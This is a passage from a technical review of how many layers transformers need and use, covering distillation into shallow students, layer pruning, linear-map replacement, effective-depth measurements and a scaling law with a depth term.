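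Six layers can therefore represent nearly all of what the teachers do on these tasks, but the experiment does not show that ordinary training would have failed to find the solution. Each student started as a copy of evenly spaced teacher layers. When Jeon and colleagues left the teacher's outputs out of training, so that the π0.5 student learned only from recorded movements, it still succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 94.6% for full distillation, so much of the solution probably came from the copied weights. They also report 87% for a separate, smaller model, but the part that produces movements has 16 layers, so this result does not test depth.

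The students also apply more than six layers in sequence. To produce a movement, the model starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes, each through all the layers of its action head. With ten passes, for example, a six-layer head would apply 60 layers and an 18-layer head 180. The repeated passes could make up for some of the missing layers, although only the partly refined movement carries over from one pass to the next, and it holds far less information than a residual stream.

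On real robots, the students often outperformed their teachers. A six-layer student sorted rubbish correctly in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 for its teacher. Jeon and colleagues attribute this mainly to speed, because the student took 78 milliseconds to respond instead of 130 and so reacted to more recent images. This practical advantage of shallow models is unrelated to which functions they can represent.

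A student that starts from evenly spaced layers of its teacher seems to keep the order of the teacher's computation. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student initialised from every other GPT-2 layer. The student's last-layer vectors were more similar to those from the teacher's last layer than to those from its sixth. The student had compressed the whole computation into half as many layers, although its starting weights already favoured this outcome.

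### One layer applied many times

In *A one-step generation model with a Single-Layer Transformer* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a single-layer student learns from a teacher that generates an image in one pass through 28 layers. The student applies its layer K times, so its computation is not shallow. Training pushes its state at each step towards the teacher's state at one of a series of evenly spaced layers, which makes it a looped Transformer that follows the teacher's computation in larger steps. It has 4.3 million parameters instead of 675 million, partly because its vectors are a third as wide, which by itself makes a layer about nine times smaller.

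Wei and colleagues do not report a quality score for the student's own images. They use the student to preview images from 100 random starting points, which takes 56 milliseconds, and the teacher then generates the final image from the most promising one. The student only has to rank starting points, so its usefulness here is weak evidence that it can represent the teacher's function.

### Teachers with five rounds and with 25

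With looped language models, the number of steps in the teacher can vary while its size stays fixed. The models in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) have one layer at the start, a block of two layers that repeats, and one layer at the end. They apply 12 layers when the block runs five times and 52 when it runs 25 times.

The student replaces the loop with two layers that learn to produce the loop's final state directly. One round of the teacher's block and the teacher's last layer then process the result, for six layers in total. The student only processes the prompt. The teacher still runs all of its rounds on the end of the prompt and the answer, attending to the keys and values that the student stored. Huang and colleagues also tested the student alone, without the extra round, for four layers in total. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice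 tests.

| Parameters | Rounds | Teacher | Student reads the prompt | Loss in points | Student alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5 | 41.65% | 40.73% | 0.9 | 38.00% |
| 100 million | 25 | 41.66% | 39.25% | 2.4 | 36.19% |
| 400 million | 5 | 49.07% | 46.88% | 2.2 | 40.64% |
| 400 million | 25 | 49.45% | 45.54% | 3.9 | 39.43% |

The accuracy loss was larger for teachers with more rounds, as one would expect if the extra rounds computed something that six layers cannot reproduce. However, at 400 million parameters, the student matched the final state of the 25-round teacher more closely than that of the five-round teacher and still lost more accuracy. Huang and colleagues suspect that the deeper teacher is more sensitive to small errors in the stored keys and values. The larger loss is therefore ambiguous evidence that the extra rounds are necessary.

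Multiple-choice tests also understate the loss in performance. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, the larger teacher scored 15.6% with five rounds and 21.4% with 25. When the student processed the prompt, the scores fell to 8.4% and 4.3%.

A five-round teacher that stops after two rounds while reading the prompt applies six layers, as the students do, so comparing them shows what distillation adds at equal depth. With their main training recipe, Huang and colleagues' students were more accurate than this early-stopped teacher by 0.5 points at 100 million parameters, 0.9 at 400 million and 0.6 at 1.6 billion. These gains recover 32%, 27% and 11% of the accuracy lost by stopping early. The six-layer students therefore missed most of the benefit of the later rounds, at least with this training method.

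### Removing layers after training

Another way to get a shallower model, which takes less compute, is to delete layers from a trained one and fine-tune what remains. Unlike deleting individual weights, as in *Train Large, Then Compress*, this reduces the number of sequential steps.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers from language models with 32 to 80 layers. They looked for a run of layers whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as its input, deleted it and connected the layers on either side. They then fine-tuned the model on a few hundred million tokens of web text to repair the damage. In most models, the layers that changed the direction least were in the deeper half, but the last layer was usually an exception and had to stay.

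Removing layers barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions until a large share of them were gone, when accuracy fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing about half of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

Other measures got worse as soon as any layers were removed. The loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with each layer, and scores fell on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. To check whether the mathematics scores fell because the problems require long written answers, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering the exam questions. Accuracy on those questions still stayed flat, so they concluded that deeper layers matter more for complex computation than for storing knowledge. This fits with *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers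 in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), in which removing layers from a Llama model hurt mathematical problem solving across more of the network than it hurt HellaSwag.

The exam scores stayed flat partly because of how they were measured. A multiple-choice answer counts as correct if the right option scores highest, however narrowly, so the probabilities can get worse for a while before the answer changes. The steady rise in the loss suggests that this was happening. A successful copy is therefore evidence of the shallower model's capacity only on the inputs and measure that researchers tested.

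Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from each model. They then tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it on answers written by its original version, which is a form of distillation. In one setting, a Llama model kept 91% of its original score on multiple-choice tests. The same kind of repair brought Llama back to only 63% on tasks that require writing out a solution or a program.

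They then gave the pruned models a more favourable test by fine-tuning all the weights on the original models' answers to GSM8K training problems. The scores rose a great deal but stayed well below those of the original models:

| Model | Best score after repair | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral | 11.3% | 46.1% |

Shrestha and colleagues found that removing one layer near the middle of the Llama model sharply lowered its accuracy on basic arithmetic. They asked for the first token of the answer to questions such as (7 + 5) − 6, which requires no written reasoning. In a Qwen model, removing layer 23 caused many more unbalanced parentheses in programs. Some layers therefore do specific work that fine-tuning did not easily move to other layers.

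### Replacing layers with a linear map

Models that make predictions from tables give the clearest case of unnecessary depth. They read labelled rows in the prompt and predict the label of a new row, much like the in-context regression models. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) replaced consecutive layers in each of eight such models with one affine map, which multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a constant. The map was fitted by regression on a few hundred vectors, without labels. It cannot move information between rows, so the shortened model has fewer rounds of look-ups.

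Replacing half of the layers with linear maps lowered each model's median AUROC by at most 0.002. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The replaced layers did contribute, since most models did no better than guessing when only one layer was kept and nothing replaced the others. But their computation was simple enough for a linear map to approximate.

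Keeping only one layer worked well for some models, but TabPFNv2 lost 0.10 on average. For the six models that process each row as a single vector, the largest average loss was 0.128, on a dataset whose labels follow a logical rule about the columns. Even with tabular data, the cases that need more layers seem to be those that require more computation.

Cannistraci and Vogt also compared their shortened models with ordinary training, which most of these studies don't do. They shortened a small 12-layer model to several depths and trained models of the same depths from scratch. The two kinds scored within 0.011 of each other. A six-layer model trained from scratch matched the 12-layer one, so the last six layers added nothing to final accuracy. The comparison doesn't show whether those layers sped up learning.

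### Failed copies and other models of the same depth

The student's results in Huang and colleagues' experiments do not mark the limit of what four layers can represent, because another four-layer model did better. With their best training method, the 400-million-parameter student used alone averaged 43.8%. An ordinary four-layer model of about the same size, trained directly on text, averaged 44.1% and also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 4.68 instead of 5.14. The student trained on only a quarter as many tokens as its teacher and had to use the teacher's first and last layers unchanged.

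The repair of pruned models also looks incomplete. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a Llama model cut from 32 layers to 16 and then distilled on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning on the original model's answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. An ordinary 12-layer model that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch on 344 billion tokens scored 48.8%. The comparison is rough, because the 12-layer model has wider layers and roughly five billion parameters to Minitron's four billion, and the training data and test conditions also differ. But a gap this large suggests that Minitron's score is not limited by its having only 16 layers. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible.

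## What trained language models do with their layers

Researchers can also inspect what each layer of a trained model does. Much of this work tries to measure a model's effective depth, meaning how many of its layers do distinct, necessary work rather than make small refinements. The studies below mostly examine existing language models, some of them at several points in pretraining, and none tests what a shallower language model could have learned. A deep model may also solve a task in more steps than necessary, as the six-layer k-hop models trained on little data did. Someone who inspected only those models might have concluded that the task needs their last layers.

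### Building in the first half, refining in the second

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts asked whether deeper models compose more steps or spread the same work over more layers. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and took most of their measurements on ten grade-school math problems.

They first compared the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream with the length of the stream itself. This ratio was steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is unavoidable because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. If all the additions were equally long and perpendicular to each other, layer 40's addition would be 16% as long as the stream and layer 80's would be 11%. That decline is gradual, so it does not explain the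 sharp drop.

The direction of the additions changed at the same point. Through most of the first half, they pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that the layers were erasing information. In the second half, they pointed partly along it, strengthening what was already there.

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers added. The change was large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second half. Yet skipping a late layer affected the model's output about as much as skipping an early one. Late layers therefore matter for the prediction but depend little on each other.

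Another version of the test skipped the layer only for tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect. The effect should be weaker for late layers, because they have fewer layers above them through which later tokens could use their results, but this too should produce a gradual decline.

Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the state after an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. From around the middle of the model, these early predictions began to converge on the final one. They conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the probabilities for the current token.

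The pattern is common but not universal. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently, and the model combined their results from about layer 40 on. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on 26 protein sequence models from seven families, which mostly showed the same pattern of late refinement. The exception was ESM3, in which skipping layers in the first half had relatively little effect.

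Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models do new kinds of computation by comparing two Qwen 2.5 models, with 28 and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's state from the smaller one's. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both models. The researchers take this as evidence that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

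This test is weaker than the skipping experiments. Both models start from the same tokens and end with similar predictions, so some match between relative positions is likely whatever happens in between. A new intermediate result could also take up a small part of the state and barely affect the prediction error. The researchers tested only one pair of models and acknowledge that others need checking.

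Deeper models perform better, even if they use their layers inefficiently. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance across 132 models on a public leaderboard, after controlling for the width of the model and of its feed-forward blocks. A comparison of existing models can't show why, since deeper models may also be newer or have more training data.

### Whether harder questions use more layers

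If models composed intermediate results layer by layer, they should rely on later layers for harder questions. Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of hops in multi-hop questions.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. They defined effective depth in three ways, as the layer at which

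- the layers' additions switch from pointing against the stream to pointing along it,
- the logit lens prediction has covered half of its largest distance from the final one, or
- the five likeliest tokens under the logit lens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

The table shows effective depth as a share of all layers, for the instruction-tuned models on grade-school math problems.

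| Parameters | Layers | Direction switch | Half the distance | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The share of effective layers changes little with model size, and Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers. But a stable share also means that the number of effective layers grows, here from 20 to 46 by the direction measure, which fits equally well with larger models doing more steps of useful work. The share also depends on the measure. By top-five overlap, the three larger models' most likely answers start to resemble the final ones only after more than nine-tenths of the layers.

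Models trained to write long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth by these measures than the models they were built from. Hu and colleagues infer that such models reason better because they write more, while the computation for each token stays about as deep. They also found little difference in effective depth between everyday sentence completion, grade-school mathematics and competition problems. They acknowledge that their measures are unstable. By the half-distance measure, one 1.5-billion-parameter model had an effective depth of 1 on the grade-school problems and 24 on the competition ones.

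Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that averaging over many tokens had hidden the effect, because a harder problem can make a written solution longer without making any single token harder to compute. They therefore used short stories about families, in which the model had to combine between 2 and 10 stated relationships and name the resulting one in a single word.

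In four of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the task, so their results can't tell us how many layers it takes to solve the long chains.

They also traced where information went by changing one relationship in a story and then restoring a single internal state from the original version. If restoring the state at the changed word no longer brings back the original answer, the information has already moved to other tokens. With longer chains of relationships, the information generally moved at earlier layers.

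The effect was clearest in GPT-2 and Pythia models that Curth and colleagues trained further on the task. When training changed all the weights, answers to harder questions appeared at later layers, especially in the larger models. These models did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relationships, which were longer than any in their training, and lost their general language ability. When training changed only the attention weights, the models kept their performance on the longer chains and their general language ability, but their answers appeared at about the same layer for every chain length. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to use all its layers on chains of up to 10 relationships has none left for longer ones.

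Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when they trained the models to predict only the answers and not the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. Further training of a finished Llama model on the same arithmetic barely changed how it used its layers. This agrees with the finding that models grown in stages use their last layers more. The same architecture can use its depth quite differently depending on its training.

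### Low scores in untrained models

Some measures of effective depth give low scores to any network with a residual stream. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define one that compares the model's states after each layer. It equals 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. The effective depth is therefore 1 if all the states are identical and equals the number of layers if they have nothing in common.

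If every layer made an addition of equal size, unrelated to all the others, the state after layer 21 would still contain everything in the state after layer 20, and their similarity would be 20/21. In general, the similarity between layer ℓ and a later layer m would be ℓ/m. Averaging over all pairs in a model with L layers gives an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. For 32 layers it is 1.94, even though no layer's addition duplicates another's.

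Fifteen of the 16 language models that Gahtan and colleagues measured scored below this reference, mostly because their layers' additions were correlated. But untrained models with random weights had similar scores. OLMo-2-7B, with 32 layers, scored about 1.2 both before and after training. A low score therefore does not show that a model leaves layers unused. The skipping experiments avoid this problem because they test what depends on a layer, not how similar its input and output are.

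Reading predictions from the middle of a model also has a flaw, because the output step is fitted to the kind of vectors the last layer produces. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, cut layers from a small Qwen model and found that it became overconfident. Dividing all its scores by a single number corrected this and removed 16.5% of the apparent damage, so that part did not come from missing computation. The same overconfidence could affect the half-distance measure used by Hu and colleagues, but not top-five overlap, since dividing all the scores by one number leaves their order unchanged.

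### Composition, smooth dynamics or averaging

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) describe three ways a model could use additional layers and work out what each would look like inside the model.

| Regime | What an added layer does | What a trained model should show |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | takes a new step that builds on earlier results | simple inputs stop changing early, and deeper models add new layers after the ones they share with shallower models |
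| Smooth dynamics | divides one gradual change into finer steps | each layer changes the state less as depth grows, and neighbouring layers change it in similar directions |
| Averaging | makes another estimate of the same result | each layer changes the state less as depth grows, and neighbouring layers change it in largely unrelated directions |

Liu and colleagues passed about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers, and measured the angle by which each layer turned each token's vector. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. The layers between them made smaller turns, which for 99.6% of tokens were spread evenly at roughly 26 degrees per layer. The vectors of the other 0.4% stopped turning early, as composition predicts for simple inputs, but the tokens they checked from this group were the first tokens in documents.

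In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turned the residual stream by smaller angles, roughly in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The residual stream alone would not produce such a fast decline, since the average angle would shrink only like 1/√L if the layers' additions were equally long and perpendicular to each other. Liu and colleagues conclude that composition does not describe most layers on most tokens. They got similar results with Qwen 2.5 models and, less clearly, with the OPT family.

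Neighbouring layers changed the state in mostly unrelated directions, which is evidence against smooth dynamics. Such layers could still be estimating the same thing. Suppose 24 layers each add a vector of length 1, and any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Each vector then consists of a shared part of length 0.32 and an individual part of length 0.95. The shared parts add up to 7.6, while the individual parts partly cancel and add up to about 4.6. With 96 layers that each add a vector a quarter as long, the shared total is still 7.6 and the individual total falls to 2.3. The same averaging gave a 1/L curve in the regression task.

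Liu and colleagues also trained small networks without attention, with 6 to 48 layers, to copy a 128-layer teacher. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, its computation was smooth, and the students' excess loss fell like 1/L³ once training had converged. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, the loss fell like 1/L, and the students' internal angles resembled those of the language models. The exponent distinguishes the two cases only after enough training. Early in training, it was also near 1 for the smooth teacher, and it stayed there much longer when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked. Many of a language model's next-token predictions are also sharply peaked, so an exponent near 1 does not rule out smooth dynamics with unfinished training.

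### A loss formula with a separate term for depth

To find the exponent for real language models, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = a/width^α + b/depth^β + c/tokens^γ + E,

where tokens is the amount of training text, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are fitted constants. The data came from the Chinchilla study, which trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. After leaving out the 40 points with the highest loss, they had 203. The fit gave α = 0.98 ± 0.08, β = 1.2 ± 0.3 and γ = 0.30 ± 0.01, and it missed the measured losses by 0.4% on average. Counting only the layers between the first and the last gave β = 1.1 ± 0.2.

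If the formula is right, a shallow model never catches up with a deeper one of the same width, however much text both train on. Bordelon and colleagues' formula for linear attention implies the same. For β = 1.2, doubling the number of layers reduces the depth term to 44% of its value. The formula also implies that the best width and depth grow in proportion when α and β both equal 1, so a model with eight times as many parameters should be twice as wide and twice as deep. Liu and colleagues assumed the separate terms in their formula, whereas Bordelon and colleagues derived theirs.

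If depth mainly sped up learning, the formula would need a term such as b/(depth^β × tokens^γ), in which the advantage of deeper models shrinks as training continues. Liu and colleagues left out terms that mix different resources because they expect them to be small for large models. The 40 points they excluded came mostly from early in training, where an effect on speed would be easiest to see. The fit therefore shows that the data are compatible with a lasting depth gap, but it was not set up to detect a gap that shrinks with training.

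The Chinchilla models also make it hard to separate depth from width, because they get wider as they get deeper. Liu and colleagues found that depth in these models grows roughly like width^0.67. As a result, the fitted depth term falls like width^(−0.80) and the width term like width^(−0.98), which are nearly the same shape. This probably explains the large uncertainty in β. Refitting resampled versions of the data gave a β of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. That smaller error is hard to reconcile with the original estimate of 1.2 ± 0.3 and is probably too optimistic.

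*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to calculate the best balance of width and depth. It cautions that neither its own fit nor an analysis based on such coefficients separately measures the error from too little processing.

### What layers compute only together

Averaging implies that layers work largely in parallel. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much they depend on one another. Suppose that layer i turns a state h into h + g_i(h), and that layer j follows and adds g_j. Since layer j receives the state that layer i has already changed, it adds g_j(h + g_i(h)). Without layer i it would have added g_j(h). The joint part of the two layers is the difference,

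U = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h).

U also equals the result of running both layers, minus the result of running each one alone, plus the original input h. For example, suppose h = 1, layer i adds 1, and layer j adds the square of its input. Both layers together give 2 + 4 = 6, and each one alone gives 2, so U = 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. This is the 4 that layer j adds after layer i, minus the 1 it would add by itself. If layer j added the same amount whatever its input, U would be zero.

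For three layers, the method takes the result of running all three, subtracts the results of the three pairs, adds the results of the three single layers and subtracts the input. The remainder, U, is the part that requires all three layers. The method works for any number of layers k, called the order, but needs 2^k runs, so Kim and Lim stopped at six. Their score is the length of U divided by the length of what the last layer in the group actually adds.

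They applied this to groups of neighbouring layers in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. They compared each final model with its random starting weights or, if these were unavailable, with its earliest released version.

| Model | Stage | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | start | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-6.9B | end | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
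| Amber-7B | start | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Amber-7B | end | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The score rose during pretraining in all 35 combinations of model and order, by a factor of 1.6 to 64. In Pythia-1.4B, it began to rise only after about two billion tokens. Training therefore makes layers depend more on each other, while untrained layers mostly act separately at the higher orders.

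The score can exceed 1, as it does at 1.40, so it is not a share of the layer's work. At order six, U combines 32 versions of the last layer's addition, each computed with different earlier layers missing. Removing layers produces states that did not occur in training. If each version contained a random deviation a quarter as long as the real addition, the deviations alone would add up to 1.4 times the addition's length. Some of the growth at high orders may therefore reflect erratic responses to unfamiliar states instead of an orderly six-step computation.

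Kim and Lim then tested whether the joint part, U, matters for the model's output. They subtracted U from the residual stream right after the last layer of the group, ran the remaining layers as usual, and compared the damage with that from subtracting a random vector of the same length. For two layers, subtracting U amounts to running them side by side on the same input h, since the result is h + g_i(h) + g_j(h).

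Removing the joint part did more damage than removing the random vector in all 35 cases. At order three in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector doubled it. The margin was often much narrower. The factors were 1,253 and 898 at order six in the same model, and they were 1.1 and 1.04 at order four in Amber-7B. The damage probably also varies a lot with the position of the group. Deleting one block of four layers from Pythia-410M raised its perplexity from 35 to 127, and deleting another raised it to almost 24,000.

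### Similar layers that depend on each other

Evenly sized changes and strong joint dependence can occur in the same model. For example, each layer might halve the remaining error, like the gradient steps in the regression task. If the correct answer is 4 and the first guess is 0, the predictions are 2, 3 and 3.5. The second layer adds 1, but without the first it would have added 2. The joint part is the difference, 1, which equals what the second layer actually adds, so the score is 1. The score is also 1 at every higher order, so each layer relies completely on those before it, even though all the layers do the same thing.

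A high score therefore does not prove that layers perform different steps. It does count against the simplest form of averaging, in which layers ignore each other's results, because the score would then be zero. It also counts against very fine refinement, because if each layer removed only a tenth of the remaining error, the score would be 0.11 at order two and 0.00002 at order six, far below the trained models' values.

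The two kinds of behaviour may also dominate in different layers. In Pythia-410M, joint computation was concentrated early in the model, just after the first layers. In all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar states tended to have a weaker joint part, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.66. This fits the split Csordás and colleagues found between a first half that builds on earlier results and a second half that refines. Liu and colleagues' exponent describes the loss of the whole model, so it cannot show such a split.

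Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers take different steps and the layers within a group average. In Pythia-12B, they scrambled the words "The Space Needle" in a sentence about its location, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a state at the landmark's name brought back the prediction in an earlier group of layers, and restoring the state at the word "downtown" did so in a later group. Any of several layers in a group would work, which they take as a sign of redundancy. However, the residual stream carries a restored state forward, so this would also happen if only one layer in the group performed the step.

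If this picture is right, adding layers mostly enlarges the groups, and the number of distinct steps stays the same. Kim and Lim's measure would not detect one group's dependence on another, because it covers at most six neighbouring layers. It also does not show whether layers that work together make a model more capable, or whether learning to solve harder prediction problems forces layers to work together.
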